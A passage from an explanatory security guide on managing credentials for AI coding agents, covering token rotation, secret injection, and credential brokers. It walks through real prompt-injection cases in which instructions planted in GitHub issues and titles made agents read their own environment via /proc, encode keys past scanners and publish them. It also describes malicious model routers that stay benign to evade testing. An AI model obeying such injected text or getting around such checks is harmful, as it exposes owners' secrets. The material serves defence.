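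The company's groups and roles therefore determine which employees' agents can reach which servers. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the draft standard behind the extension, still lets the authorization server that receives the grant decide whether to accept it and which scopes to give.

Model Context Protocol is advertised as providing a single audit trail across all connected servers. That trail records decisions about access but not the agent's later calls, which go directly to the MCP server without passing through the identity provider. The signed grant must name the employee and the client program, but the `act` claim is optional, so two agents working for the same employee through the same client could look identical.

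This arrangement starts with a human login, so it doesn't suit a job that belongs to no particular person, but it can keep an employee's agent running after the employee has gone home. Anthropic tells server operators that Claude obtains new grants without user interaction. Some of those grants include the time the employee last signed in. A service could use this to reject an agent whose user logged in days ago, but grants that Claude itself issues for Claude Code don't include it.

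### Renewing and revoking tokens

Refresh tokens cause trouble when several agents share one, because many authorization servers rotate them. Each time a client uses a refresh token, the server returns a new one and cancels the old one. Rotation exposes theft because if a thief and the rightful owner both hold a copy, one of them will eventually present a cancelled token. The server can then cancel every token issued from the original login.

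If two agents share a refresh token, the server can't distinguish them from an owner and a thief. Suppose agent A renews at 2:00 and receives a replacement, then agent B tries to renew with the old token at 2:05. The server receives a cancelled token and may lock out both agents until a person logs in again. Some servers allow a short grace period, which helps if the agents renew within seconds of each other, but not five minutes apart. It is safer to give each agent its own login, or to have a single process do all the renewing and hand out access tokens. Even a lone agent can be locked out if it crashes after renewing but before saving the replacement.

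Revoking a credential, which means cancelling it before it expires, does not always end access immediately. Many services check only a signed access token's signature and expiry, not whether the authorization server still considers it valid. According to Model Context Protocol, when a company removes an employee's access at the identity provider, the change takes effect immediately in all clients. Anthropic's more exact instructions say that Claude stops signing new grants for a removed user, but access tokens that a server has already issued stay valid. With one-hour tokens, a removed employee's agent could keep working for up to an hour.

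Each method gives the owner something different to cancel:

| Method | What a thief can copy from the server | How the owner cuts off new access |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The key | Delete the key |
| Device grant | The refresh token | Revoke the approval in the person's account |
| Client credentials with a secret | The client secret | Replace the secret |
| Client credentials with a signed JWT | The private key | Remove the public key from the authorization server |
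| Workload identity | Statements and tokens already issued | Remove the rule that trusts the workload |

Deleting an API key is usually enough to end access. With the other methods, the owner also has to revoke the access tokens already issued, if the service allows it, or wait for them to expire.

### How long a stolen token stays useful

If a thief is equally likely to copy a token at any moment in its lifetime, the stolen token stays usable for half that lifetime on average. That is 45 days for a 90-day key and 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute token, which is 8,640 times shorter.

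The difference between long-lived and short-lived credentials is largest when a leaked copy turns up late. Suppose the job writes its credential to a log at a random time before it expires, and a thief reads the log 30 days later. A 90-day key has a two-in-three chance of still working, while a 15-minute token will have expired about a month earlier. The nightly job is exposed even less, because its short-lived token exists only around the time of the run, so a thief who arrives at noon finds an expired one.

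Short token lifetimes help less against a fast attacker, because a program can delete every record in a DNS zone in far less than 7.5 minutes. They also make the agent depend on the authorization server. A three-hour run with 15-minute tokens needs at least twelve of them, and the job stops if the server goes down partway through. Lynch and Panchal note that temporary database passwords similarly make the agent depend on Vault being available.

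The arithmetic also holds only if the thief takes one token and leaves. An attacker who controls the agent's runtime (the machine and software it runs on) can get a new token whenever one expires, the same way the agent does, by sending the client secret, signing a JWT with the private key or asking the platform for a new identity statement. If this continues for 45 days, the attacker has access for all 45, as with the average stolen key, plus whatever time remains on the last token.

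An attacker who copies a refresh token, client secret or private key can keep getting new access tokens from another machine until the owner revokes the copied credential. With workload identity, the platform issues identity statements only to software running in the right place, so the attacker has to stay on the compromised machine to get new tokens. Cleaning that machine ends the attacker's access once the last token expires. If the owner only revokes tokens, the attacker can request more.

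This is a reason to build a fresh runtime for each run and destroy it afterwards. An attacker who gets in on Monday night then has to get in again on Tuesday. If the attacker got in through an instruction injected into a GitHub issue, and the issue is still open, Tuesday's agent may read it too. The attacker then doesn't need to steal a token, because the agent can make the harmful call with its own new, valid one.

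## Is a secret safer in an environment variable or in a file?

Secret injection means passing a credential to the program that will use it. On a Linux server, this is usually done through an environment variable or a file. A file with tight permissions leaks less often by accident, but it offers almost no extra protection against an agent that has a shell and follows a hostile instruction.

### Five ways to hand over a secret

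Linux runs each program as a process that belongs to a user account. The kernel, the core of the operating system, shows information about every process as files under the `/proc` directory. Some of those files contain secrets, and the rules about who may read them differ between files.

The worst place for a secret is the command itself, as in `dnstool update --token abc123`. The kernel puts a process's complete command line in a file, as Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_cmdline(5)* (2026) explains, and by default every user on the machine can read it. An administrator can hide these files from other users with the `hidepid` setting, which Linux man-pages' *proc(5)* describes. A program can overwrite its own command line after it starts, but the secret is visible until it does. The shell may also save the command in its history. If an agent typed the command, the secret is also in the agent's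 transcript, which goes to the model company with the next request.

An environment variable is less exposed. Only processes with the same user and group as the program, or with a special privilege that normally belongs to the administrator account, can read its variables through `/proc` (Linux man-pages, *ptrace(2)*). But a new process inherits a copy of its parent's environment (Linux man-pages, *environ(7)*). If the owner sets `DNSTOOL_TOKEN` for the agent, every command the agent runs normally gets the token, including the project's tests and any package those tests download. Deleting the variable after use doesn't fully remove it, because the `/proc` file still shows the environment as it was when the program started (Linux man-pages, *proc_pid_environ(5)*, 2026).

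Many projects keep their variables in a `.env` file, a text file of names and values that a tool loads at startup. The configuration file for a local MCP server often works the same way:

```
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "dns": {
      "command": "dns-mcp-server",
      "env": { "DNSTOOL_TOKEN": "..." }
    }
  }
}
```

The agent's client reads this file, starts the server and passes it the variables listed under `env`. The secret is then in both the file and the server's environment, and can leak from either.

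With a mounted secret file, a separate program (usually the one that starts the job) writes the secret to a file such as `/run/secrets/dns-token` and gives the job only the path. File permissions determine which accounts can read it. The file often exists only in memory, so no copy remains on the disk.

Finally, a program can read a secret from standard input, the channel that normally carries what a person types. Unblocked accepts a token this way during setup, which keeps it out of the shell history and the command line. The secret still needs a source, and Unblocked's tool then saves it in a file that only the file's owner can read.

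| Route | Who can read the secret | How it leaks by accident | Can the owner replace it without a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line argument | Every user on the machine, by default | Shell history, process listings, agent transcripts | No |
| Environment variable | The program, the programs it starts, and other processes of the same user | Debugging output, crash reports, child processes | No |
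| `.env` or MCP configuration file | Any account that can open the file, plus everyone in the row above | Commits, backups, file searches | Usually not, because the program loads it at startup |
| Mounted secret file | The accounts that the file's permissions allow | A program that prints the contents or copies them into a variable | Yes, if the platform updates the file and the program reads it again |
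| Standard input | The program that receives it, and whoever can read the original | The original, or a copy that the program saves | Only if the program accepts a new one while running |

An administrator can read the secret in every row.

The last column matters for the three-hour run with 15-minute tokens described in the previous section, but hardly at all for a nightly job that finishes in twenty minutes. During the long run, a helper process can write each new token to the same file, and each `dnstool` command then reads the latest one. With a variable, every new command inherits the token that the agent started with, which expires after 15 minutes.

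Platforms differ in how they update a secret while a program is running. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, groups those programs into units called pods. Microsoft's *Secrets rotation of environment variables and mounted secrets in pods* explains that a new value reaches a mounted file in a running pod, but reaches an environment variable only after the pod restarts. The file updates after a delay, and Kubernetes' *Secrets* lists an exception: a secret mounted with the `subPath` option never updates. systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux machines, keeps its secret files fixed for as long as the service runs, so it is better suited to the private key used to fetch tokens than to the tokens themselves.

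### The case for each

Environment variables became a common place to keep secrets partly because the alternative, writing passwords directly into code, was worse. Wiggins (2011) objected to that practice in *III. Config*, a chapter of *The Twelve-Factor App*, a guide to building web services. He proposed testing whether the owner could publish the code without compromising any credentials. Code that reads its secrets from environment variables passes this test. Wiggins added that an owner can change the variables without touching the code, and that they work in any programming language. He preferred them to configuration files because people commit those files to the repository by mistake.

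These arguments still hold for source code, but they don't cover a program that chooses its own commands. They also don't support the `.env` file, which puts the variables back into the sort of file that people commit by mistake. An agent that runs `git add .` makes this mistake easier, since the command stages every new file that the project hasn't told Git to ignore.

The argument for files is mainly that they expose secrets less while the program runs. Docker, whose software packages programs into isolated containers, warns that environment variables are often available to all processes and may end up in logs when somebody debugs an error. Docker's *Ways to set environment variables with Compose* says not to use them for passwords. The systemd project similarly objects that child processes inherit environment variables from their parents. Its own secret files aren't inherited, and the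 kernel checks permission each time a process opens one.

Agents make the accidents more likely. Suppose a build fails and the agent runs `env` to check for a missing setting. The command prints every variable, including the token, which then enters the transcript. If the token is in a file, `env` prints only the path.

Here is how the nightly job's owner could set this up with systemd:

```
[Service]
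User=nightly-agent
ExecStart=/usr/local/bin/nightly-job
LoadCredential=dns-token:/etc/nightly/dns-token
Environment=DNSTOOL_TOKEN_FILE=%d/dns-token
PrivateMounts=yes
```

The owner stores the original token in `/etc/nightly`, where only the administrator account can read it. When the job starts, systemd copies the token into a private directory that the `nightly-agent` account can read, and puts the copy's path in `DNSTOOL_TOKEN_FILE` (`%d` stands for that directory). The last line hides the directory from other services. When the job ends, systemd removes the copy. The owner can also encrypt the original with a key tied to the server's security chip, so that the token can't be read from a stolen disk or backup without that chip.

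A mounted file is only as safe as its source. In one of Docker's examples, the secret comes from `./my_secret.txt`, a plain file in the project folder, where an agent working outside the container could find it with an ordinary search. Kubernetes stores secrets unencrypted in its central database by default, and anyone allowed to create a pod in a namespace (a subdivision of the system) can read any secret in that namespace. An agent with permission to deploy software could therefore read the secret without opening the mounted file.

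### An agent with a shell can read both

Suppose a stranger uses an issue to persuade the agent to look for the DNS token. The first of these commands prints the token if it is in a variable, and the second prints it if it is in a file.

```
$ printenv DNSTOOL_TOKEN
$ cat "$DNSTOOL_TOKEN_FILE"
```

The file's permissions don't help, because the agent runs as `nightly-agent`, the account meant to read the file. The kernel checks every access, as systemd's documentation says, but it lets the agent read the file. Encryption doesn't help either, because systemd has already decrypted the token for the job.

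Standard input is slightly safer if a separate, long-running process receives the secret this way and keeps it only in memory. The agent then has no variable or file to open, and would have to read the other process's memory, as a debugger does. Many Linux systems include a security module called Yama, which by default lets an ordinary process do this only to its own descendants. Yama doesn't restrict reading another process's environment through `/proc`, so it doesn't protect a secret in a variable. Its default also doesn't protect the secret in memory if the agent itself starts the program that holds it, because that program is then the agent's descendant.

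A separate user account is a firmer boundary. The owner could create an account called `dns-updater`, let only that account read the token, and run `dnstool` under it. The kernel would then stop `nightly-agent` from opening the token file or reading `dnstool`'s environment, so it would no longer matter much whether the token is in a variable or a file. The boundary fails if the agent can become administrator, for example because its account can run `sudo` without a password. Containers have a similar weakness. Kubernetes warns that one running in "privileged" mode can reach every secret in use on its machine.

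The Kubernetes documentation suggests the same kind of boundary for a web service that signs messages. One container deals with users and never sees the signing key, while a second holds the key and answers simple signing requests. An attacker must then trick the first container into doing "something rather arbitrary", which may be harder than making it read a file. That reasoning is weaker for an agent, because a well-worded issue may be enough to make it send an arbitrary request. The boundary keeps an attacker from copying the token and using it elsewhere later, but it doesn't stop the agent from asking `dnstool` to make a bad change.

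### Cleaning the environment is not enough

As a simpler defence, some coding agents remove secrets from the environment that a shell command inherits. The agent's own process keeps its keys because it needs them to call the model. If the agent runs `printenv`, the output won't include the removed secrets.

Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, described how to get around this. He tested three agents that run in GitHub Actions, one each from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, and all three leaked credentials. He worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on two of them. GitHub Actions runs each job on a CI runner, a machine that automatically builds, tests or deploys code when a repository changes.

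Two of the attacks were fairly direct. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security flaws, copied the pull request's title into the model's prompt, set no limits on the agent's tools and let the agent inherit every environment variable on the runner. Instructions injected into the title were enough to make the agent find its own API key and a GitHub token and publish them in a review comment. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its API key in a public comment after the researchers planted instructions in an issue and its comments.

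GitHub's Copilot agent had more protection. It cleaned the shell's environment, scanned its changes for secrets before publishing them and used a firewall to limit network access. None of this stopped the leak:

- The shell command ran as a child of the agent, whose main process and MCP server still had their full environments. The command could read those environments through `/proc`, and Guan found four credentials in the MCP server's alone.
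- The scanner searched for familiar token formats, and the agent had encoded the text so that it no longer matched them.
- The firewall allowed traffic to github.com, because Copilot has to send its finished work there. The credentials left in a pull request.

An outsider could not do this to every project. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs that run on a pull request from a fork (a contributor's own copy of the repository), though some projects override this. The Copilot attack also needed a maintainer to assign the issue to the agent. The maintainer would have had little reason to hesitate, because GitHub doesn't display the part of the issue that contained the instructions.

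The companies mostly made this particular attack harder. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid Guan $100 and blocked `ps`, the command that had listed the other processes. Guan replied that another command can read the same information, and that a safer design allows only the few tools an agent needs. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix, and that Google added protective instructions to its prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue, but later reopened it, paid $500 and called the exposure an architectural limitation that it was working to restrict further.

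A stronger sandbox can stop a shell command from seeing other processes. Anthropic had one for the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs its coding agent on a CI runner, but Microsoft found a gap in the sandbox and published the details on 5 June 2026.

The Action's shell tool, Bash, could run inside the sandbox with a cleaned environment, and the cleaning switched on automatically if people without write access to the repository could trigger the job. But the agent's file-opening tool, Read, ran outside the sandbox in the agent's own process, which still had the Anthropic API key in its environment.

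In Microsoft's test, text that an outsider could have put in an issue led the agent to use its Read tool on the `/proc` file that contains the agent's own environment variables. The kernel allowed the read because its access check always passes when a process inspects itself. Neither the model's training to refuse such disclosures nor GitHub's secret scanning stopped the leak. An attacker could then have collected the key from an issue comment, a web request or the job's log, depending on how the project had set up the agent.

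Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in version 2.1.128 by making Read reject several files under `/proc`. This closes the route Microsoft used, but it is another blocklist. Microsoft points out that if Read had run in the same sandbox as Bash, the key would not have been in its environment. As long as the key stays in the agent's process, any new tool that runs there needs its own protection.

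The flaw was also hard to spot from outside. Microsoft's researchers first had an AI model probe the running system for an hour, and it found nothing they could use. They found the flaw after giving the model the Action's code and directing its search. An owner can check more simply by adding a harmless variable with a recognizable value to the agent's environment and trying to read it through every tool the agent has, including file readers and MCP servers. Testing only the shell would have missed the flaw in Read.

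### The Rule of Two

Since each of these defences failed separately, Microsoft recommends limiting what any one workflow combines. It borrows Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, under which an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data, including secrets.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

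Meta offers the rule as a stopgap until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The reasoning is that removing any one property blocks a step in the attack. If no stranger can write to the agent, nobody can inject instructions. If the agent has no secrets or private data, an attacker who injects instructions has nothing to steal. If the agent cannot send or change anything, it cannot leak a secret it reads.

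Two properties can still be enough to cause harm. Microsoft found an attempted attack in a copy of a well-known documentation project, where an AI bot handled new issues. The attacker asked for a "diagnostic telemetry" feature and gave the bot step-by-step instructions. The bot added hidden code to a page and could open a pull request with the change. If a maintainer had merged it, the site's visitors would have run a script that sent their login sessions to the attacker. The attacker didn't need to read any secret, only to get the bot to write the change and a maintainer to accept it. Microsoft thinks the attacker was using the copy to test methods to use elsewhere.

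The nightly job has all three properties, and moving the DNS token from a variable to a file doesn't change that. But the owner can split the job into parts that run under different accounts.

| Part | Reads strangers' text? | Secret it holds | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that writes the fix | Yes | Model key | Files in one folder |
| Script that opens the pull request | Only as data to copy | Repository token | Pull requests |
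| Script that updates DNS | No | DNS token | The preview record |

The agent leaves its fix in a folder as a patch, a file that lists the changed lines. A script that contains no model picks up the patch and opens the pull request. Another script points `preview.example.com` at the project's preview server, using an address that the owner wrote down beforehand. Someone can still mislead the agent by requesting a different address in an issue, but the agent can no longer act on that request.

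The pull request script doesn't break the rule, even though it handles untrusted text, has a token and contacts GitHub, because it doesn't interpret the text. This holds only if it never runs anything the agent wrote. Git can run small programs called hooks from inside a repository's folder when somebody commits or pushes. If the script worked in the agent's folder, the agent could leave a hook there that would run with access to the repository token. The script should therefore apply the patch to a fresh copy of the code and leave testing to a job without secrets. It should also reject patches that change workflow files, because GitHub may later run those with other credentials.

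The agent still needs a key to call the model, so in the simplest setup that key stays in the same process that handles text from strangers. Microsoft advises giving each workflow its own key with the fewest possible permissions, and watching for calls from new addresses or sudden jumps in use. This limits the damage from a stolen key and makes the theft easier to notice.

A firewall that lets the agent contact only the model company would not fully protect the key, because the agent's patch becomes public. An attacker could use an injected issue to make the agent write the key into the fix in disguised form, and the script would publish it. The Copilot credentials leaked through a pull request in much the same way. A maintainer might notice the odd text in the morning, but by then the attacker could have had the key for hours. To prevent this, the owner has to keep the model key out of the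 agent's runtime and have another process add it to the agent's requests.

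## Can an agent use a credential it never sees?

A credential broker is a separate process that holds a secret and adds it to the agent's outgoing requests. The agent can use the credential but cannot read it, print it or write it into a patch. Anthropic, Vercel and Cloudflare have described versions of this design, according to *Agent Proxy*, a launch announcement from Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets.

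Suppose the nightly job's owner moves the model key to a broker on a second server. The agent gets a placeholder, a made-up string that stands in for the key. Here is the start of one request to an imaginary model company, first as it leaves the agent and then as it leaves the broker:

```
POST /v1/messages HTTP/1.1
Host: api.model.example
x-api-key: placeholder-7f3a

POST /v1/messages HTTP/1.1
Host: api.model.example
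x-api-key: (the real key)
```

Between the two versions, and after them, the following happens:

1. The agent's software sends the request to the broker, because a variable called `HTTPS_PROXY` gives the broker's address as the route for web traffic.
2. The broker checks that this agent may use it.
3. The broker looks up `api.model.example` in the owner's list of hosts and keys.
4. It replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.
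5. The model company checks the key as usual and replies to the broker, which returns the reply to the agent.

The agent can often send a request without the key, and the broker adds the key in a header. A placeholder helps when the service expects the key somewhere else. The messaging service Telegram, for example, expects it in the web address. A placeholder also helps with software that won't send a request without something that looks like a key. Infisical notes that agents also often refuse to try without one.

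*Credential proxy*, a tutorial from the machine-learning tools company ZenML, demonstrates on a laptop how an agent can use a credential it never sees. The agent requests a page from a private wiki without sending a token, the proxy adds one, and the wiki returns the page. A search of the agent's environment during the run finds no wiki token. If the agent contacts the wiki directly, it gets a 401 (unauthorized) error.

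### Changing an encrypted request

HTTPS encrypts a request all the way from the program to the service. An ordinary proxy can see which host the program is connecting to but cannot read the data it forwards. A broker has to change that data, so it ends the agent's encrypted connection itself and opens a second one to the service.

The agent's software would normally reject a broker that answers as `api.model.example`, because it requires a certificate for that name signed by a certificate authority it trusts. The owner creates a private certificate authority and adds it to the trusted list on the agent's machine. The broker can then produce a certificate that the software will accept for any host the agent contacts.

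Anyone who obtained that authority's signing key could impersonate any website to the agent. According to Infisical's *Standalone Agent Proxy*, the company limits this risk by never letting the main signing key leave its server. When the broker starts, it creates its own key, and the server signs a seven-day certificate that allows the broker to issue website certificates but not to create further authorities. The broker then issues a 24-hour certificate for each host.

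The `connect` command starts the agent with the right settings, including the variables that common tools check for trusted certificates. A tool that reads none of those variables will reject the broker's certificate. If a tool ignores `HTTPS_PROXY`, its request will bypass the broker and arrive without a key.

### One key, one host

The owner ties each key to a host in advance. If the agent could choose where the broker sends a key, an attacker could get the key just by injecting an instruction that names their own server.

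*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a flaw in LiteLLM, an open-source proxy that holds a team's keys for several model companies. Any logged-in user could redirect a request to a server of their choice, and LiteLLM would send its own key there. The software checked requests against a list of forbidden settings, but the list was incomplete and the check skipped nested fields. LiteLLM's developers released fixes in August 2026. Pairing each key with a fixed host is safer because a request then cannot change where the key is sent.

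The pairing doesn't prevent every leak. If the owner lets the broker replace placeholders anywhere in a request to GitHub, the agent could open a public issue with the placeholder in its text, and the broker would publish the real token. Infisical makes the owner list which parts of a request to search for placeholders (the path, query, headers or body). The safe choice is to list only the part where the service expects the credential.

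Host names also depend on DNS. An agent that can edit the DNS records of `example.com` could point a host under that domain at an attacker's machine. Control of a host's DNS is usually enough to get a valid certificate for it, so the broker would accept the connection and send the key. An agent that can edit a domain's DNS shouldn't also have a brokered key for a service on that domain.

By default, Infisical's broker forwards requests to unlisted hosts without attaching a key, so that the agent can read documentation and install packages. This does not expose the key, but a prompt-injected agent can still send the project's private files anywhere. The `block` setting rejects requests to unlisted hosts, so the owner has to list every host the job needs.

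### How the agent logs in to the broker

A broker that served every caller would let anyone on the network use all its keys. Infisical gives the agent and the broker separate identities. The agent's identity has a permission called Proxy, which lets it use a key without reading it. Only the broker's identity can read the key.

The agent sends its own short-lived token with every request. The broker returns 407 if the token is missing and 403 if it is invalid, expired or revoked. It then checks with the Infisical server which services this agent may use, and checks again every 60 seconds. If an owner revokes the agent's permission, the agent therefore loses access within about a minute.

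A thief who copies the agent's token can't use it to fetch keys. The token only allows requests through the broker to services the agent could already use. The thief must also be able to reach the broker, which Infisical advises keeping on a private network. But the agent's machine still needs a way to get the token. Infisical's basic setup uses a client ID and secret, so the first-secret problem remains in a milder form. Infisical recommends workload identity instead where the hosting platform supports it.

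Two smaller precautions matter for agents that can edit files. Infisical doesn't read the broker's address from the project's configuration file, because anyone who changed that file could route the agent's traffic through another machine. `connect` also won't start if the agent's identity can already read a secret that the broker is meant to keep from the agent.

A broker also makes error codes harder to interpret. A 403 from the broker can mean that the agent's own token has expired or that the host isn't on the list. If the broker itself lacks permission to read a key, it forwards the request without one, and the resulting 401 looks like an expired key. Whoever investigates the failed run needs the broker's log as well as the agent's.

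### From any request to one operation

ZenML warns that its proxy adds the key to any request for a listed host, whatever the path or method. For Cloudflare, that would include requests to update or delete the preview record. Infisical has since deprecated the Agent Proxy described above in favour of Agent Vault, which has the same basic design but can limit a key to certain methods and paths. Such limits can allow updates and block deletions, but they can't restrict which address an update sets, because the address is in the request body.

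*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a research prototype of a broker that checks the body too. The agent must first ask the broker for permission to perform one kind of operation. If the owner's policy allows it, the agent receives a handle that works only in that session. Each later call includes the handle, a rising sequence number, a random value and the time, to prevent anyone from replaying a recorded call.

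CapSeal supports two kinds of operation:

- For web requests, the permission fixes the method, host and path, and limits the headers and the size. The body must match a schema, a description of which fields it may contain and which values they may have. The broker rejects any authorization header the agent supplies and adds its own.
- For SSH, the usual way to run commands on another machine, the permission fixes the host, the user and how the command must begin. One example allows three arguments and 2,048 bytes of output. The broker runs the command itself and checks the other machine's identity against a stored key.

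For the nightly job, a schema could require the DNS record's name to be `preview.example.com` and its value to be the address of the project's preview server. A prompt-injected agent could then use the token only to set the record to its correct value, even though Cloudflare's token covers the whole zone. The owner has to write such a schema for every operation, which is practical for one DNS record but much less so for an agent that does varied work.

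Jin and colleagues assume an attacker who can influence the agent's prompts, the material it reads and its tool descriptions, and who may control outside services. They also assume that the operating system isolates processes from one another and that the attacker isn't an administrator on the broker's machine, since an administrator could read the keys from memory.

They compared CapSeal with two systems that give the agent the secret directly:

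| What they measured | The two direct systems | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent disclosed the key, web requests | 100% | 0% |
| Agent disclosed the key, SSH | 0% | 0% |
| Credential used outside its permitted purpose | 0% | 0% |
| Agent finished a legitimate task | 100% | 100% |

The systems differ only in the first row, and that result is almost inevitable because an agent can't disclose a key it doesn't have. The third row is more interesting because the restrictions are meant to prevent misuse. But the attacks also failed against the direct systems, so the test isn't evidence that the restrictions stopped anything. The statistical margin in that row is up to 3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 trials per test. The prompts were also fixed templates, whereas a real attacker would change the wording after a failure.

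CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command in tests with servers on the same machine. That delay would be unnoticeable, because a model usually takes seconds to choose its next action.

### Sixteen probes

Kenney and colleagues tested a commercial broker, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They ran two experiments inside the sandbox where Corvic's agents execute code. Each experiment had access to one connector, Corvic's name for a stored key paired with its host. They wrote down the expected result of each of the 16 probes beforehand, and every result matched.

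In the GitHub experiment, the code queried GitHub for the account it was logged in as, without sending a key. GitHub returned an account, so the vault must have added the key. The researchers then looked for the key from inside the sandbox. They found no secrets in 20 environment variables or in the `/proc` file that had exposed Anthropic's key in Microsoft's test, and none of the 12 usual credential files they checked for existed.

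They also tried to make the vault send a key to the wrong place. They called three echo services, which are public websites that reply with a copy of whatever they receive, and none returned a credential. OpenAI's API also returned a missing-login error.

The other experiment used FRED, an economic data service from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and its connector didn't work. FRED expects the key in the web address, but the connector was configured to send it in a header, so FRED replied that the key was missing. No secret leaked, and the researchers counted this as a failure of function, not of security. It still weakens that half of the study a little, because without a successful login the experiment couldn't confirm that the vault was attaching a usable key to any request. The absence of a key in the echo services' responses is therefore weaker evidence than in the GitHub experiment,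 which repeated the test with two echo services.

These checks are useful, and an owner could copy most of them in an afternoon. But the researchers work for Corvic and tested their own product, they ran only 16 probes, and nobody was trying to break in. They did not test redirects, for example. If an approved host redirected a request to another address, a poorly designed broker might follow the redirect and send the key along.

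Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats before and after adding a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Four of the eight matter most here:

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| A key goes to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

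The paper's scores are judgements, not measurements. It describes prompt injection as one of the two threats whose scores change least, although that score falls by more than half. The ranking is still plausible, because a vault does most to prevent the loss of a key and least to limit what the key permits.

### What is left to steal

Infisical writes that when the agent holds no real credentials, "there is nothing for an injected instruction to exfiltrate." That is true of the credentials if the broker works and the agent can't get them some other way, but an injected instruction could still exfiltrate nearly anything else the agent can read.

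An agent that never sees a credential can't leak it, but the agent is still a confused deputy that can be tricked into misusing its access. Unless the broker or the token forbids it, the agent can still send everybody's salaries to a stranger or delete a DNS zone.

The agent may also be able to get a key of its own. Many services have an API that creates credentials and returns the new secret in the reply. If the brokered key has permission to do this, a prompt-injected agent can request another key, read it and send it to the attacker, who can then use it from anywhere without the broker. Method and path limits can prevent this, as can a brokered key that isn't allowed to create others.

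Where the broker runs also matters. Infisical's version for a developer's own computer puts the agent in a sandbox, but Infisical warns that an agent started with `--no-sandbox` can read the credential files on that computer and bypass the broker. Agent Vault doesn't sandbox the agent, and the company recommends running the broker on a different machine.

A broker is still a clear improvement for the nightly job. With the work divided as in the previous section, the model key was the last secret the agent held. With a broker, the agent holds only a placeholder, so a stranger who tries to smuggle the key out through the public patch gets nothing useful. The stranger could still make the agent waste the owner's money on model calls, but only until the run ends or reaches a spending limit.

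### Signed requests, SSH and databases

Swapping a placeholder works only when the secret itself appears in the request. Some services, including Amazon's cloud services, use signed requests instead. The program uses its secret to calculate a signature over the contents of the request, and sends the signature without the secret. If the program signs with a placeholder, the signature is wrong and the broker has nothing to swap. The broker has to replace that signature with one calculated from the real secret, so it needs to know each service's signing rules.

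SSH poses a similar problem because the program proves that it has a private key by signing data specific to that connection. Infisical's web proxy can't handle SSH, and its documentation suggests using HTTPS instead, which works for GitHub. An older feature, agent forwarding ("agent" here means a small program that holds SSH keys), lets a program request signatures without seeing the key. CapSeal rejects agent forwarding because a program that can request any signature can log in wherever the key works, so hiding the key would achieve little. Instead, CapSeal's broker runs the SSH command itself.

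Infisical has a separate product for databases, which usually have their own protocols for logging in and sending queries. It opens a port (a numbered connection point) on the agent's machine, and the agent connects there without a password. A gateway near the database supplies the real login. Infisical records each session, which lasts an hour by default. The agent can send any query that the database account permits, so the account's permissions matter as much as they would without a gateway.

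### The broker as a target

Moving every key to one place makes that place worth attacking. Infisical's broker needs permission to read every secret that any of its agents uses, so an attacker who took it over would get all of them, whereas an agent with one key in its environment could expose only that key. Jin and colleagues call their own broker a high-value target and suggest running it in a protected area of the processor that even the machine's administrator can't inspect. Kenney and colleagues cite a real case on a larger scale, from June 2024, when the AI platform Hugging Face found unauthorized access to secrets that customers had stored for their hosted applications and advised them to replace their credentials.

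The tradeoff is usually good because a broker runs fixed code and doesn't follow instructions written in GitHub issues. But it depends heavily on who operates the broker, and there is some evidence of what happens when the operator is a stranger.

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) studied model routers, which forward requests to many companies' models. People use them to pay less, to manage a single key, or to get models that aren't sold in their country. Like a broker, a router reads everything that passes through it. The University of California researchers bought access to 28 paid routers and collected 400 free ones. They sent a sandboxed coding agent's traffic through each and ran every command that came back.

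Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into the model's replies. Seventeen routers handled planted Amazon keys that somebody later used. After a cryptocurrency key planted by the researchers passed through another router, somebody took the money it controlled. Crosley, who read the paper closely, puts that loss at under $50.

Two of the nine hid what they were doing. One did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests, so a quick test would have missed it. The other attacked only when the agent seemed to be running with all its tool calls approved in advance, as unattended agents often do, and only on projects written in Rust or Go.

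The researchers also set up poorly protected routers as decoys. Other people's traffic soon flowed through them, exposing 99 credentials across 440 sessions of OpenAI's Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval. The users may never have known that their traffic passed through the decoys, since a router can forward requests to another router and the customer sees only the first.

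Most of these routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and online communities, and the study excluded those that companies run for their own staff. The rate of about 2% therefore isn't an estimate of the risk from a broker that the project's owner installs. The study is better evidence of what a router can do. If the owner sends the model key through a broker, that broker is in the same position and could read every prompt and rewrite every command.

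A broker the owner trusts helps protect credentials from an untrusted router. If the agent never holds the repository and DNS tokens, the router can't collect them from the agent's prompts. But the router can still change the agent's commands. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blocks downloads from unlisted websites and installations of unlisted packages. According to Crosley, it stopped every simple attack and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands, but an attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time, for example by putting the malicious file on an approved website.

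The user cannot prove that a command is the one the model wrote. That would require the model company to sign its replies, and Liu and colleagues found no major company that does. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the router in protected hardware that can prove which code it is running, and the prototype blocked all four kinds of attack from the earlier study. But the router's operator would have to adopt it, and a dishonest operator has little reason to. Connecting the broker directly to the model company is easier for the nightly job's owner.

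## How narrow can a credential's permissions be made?

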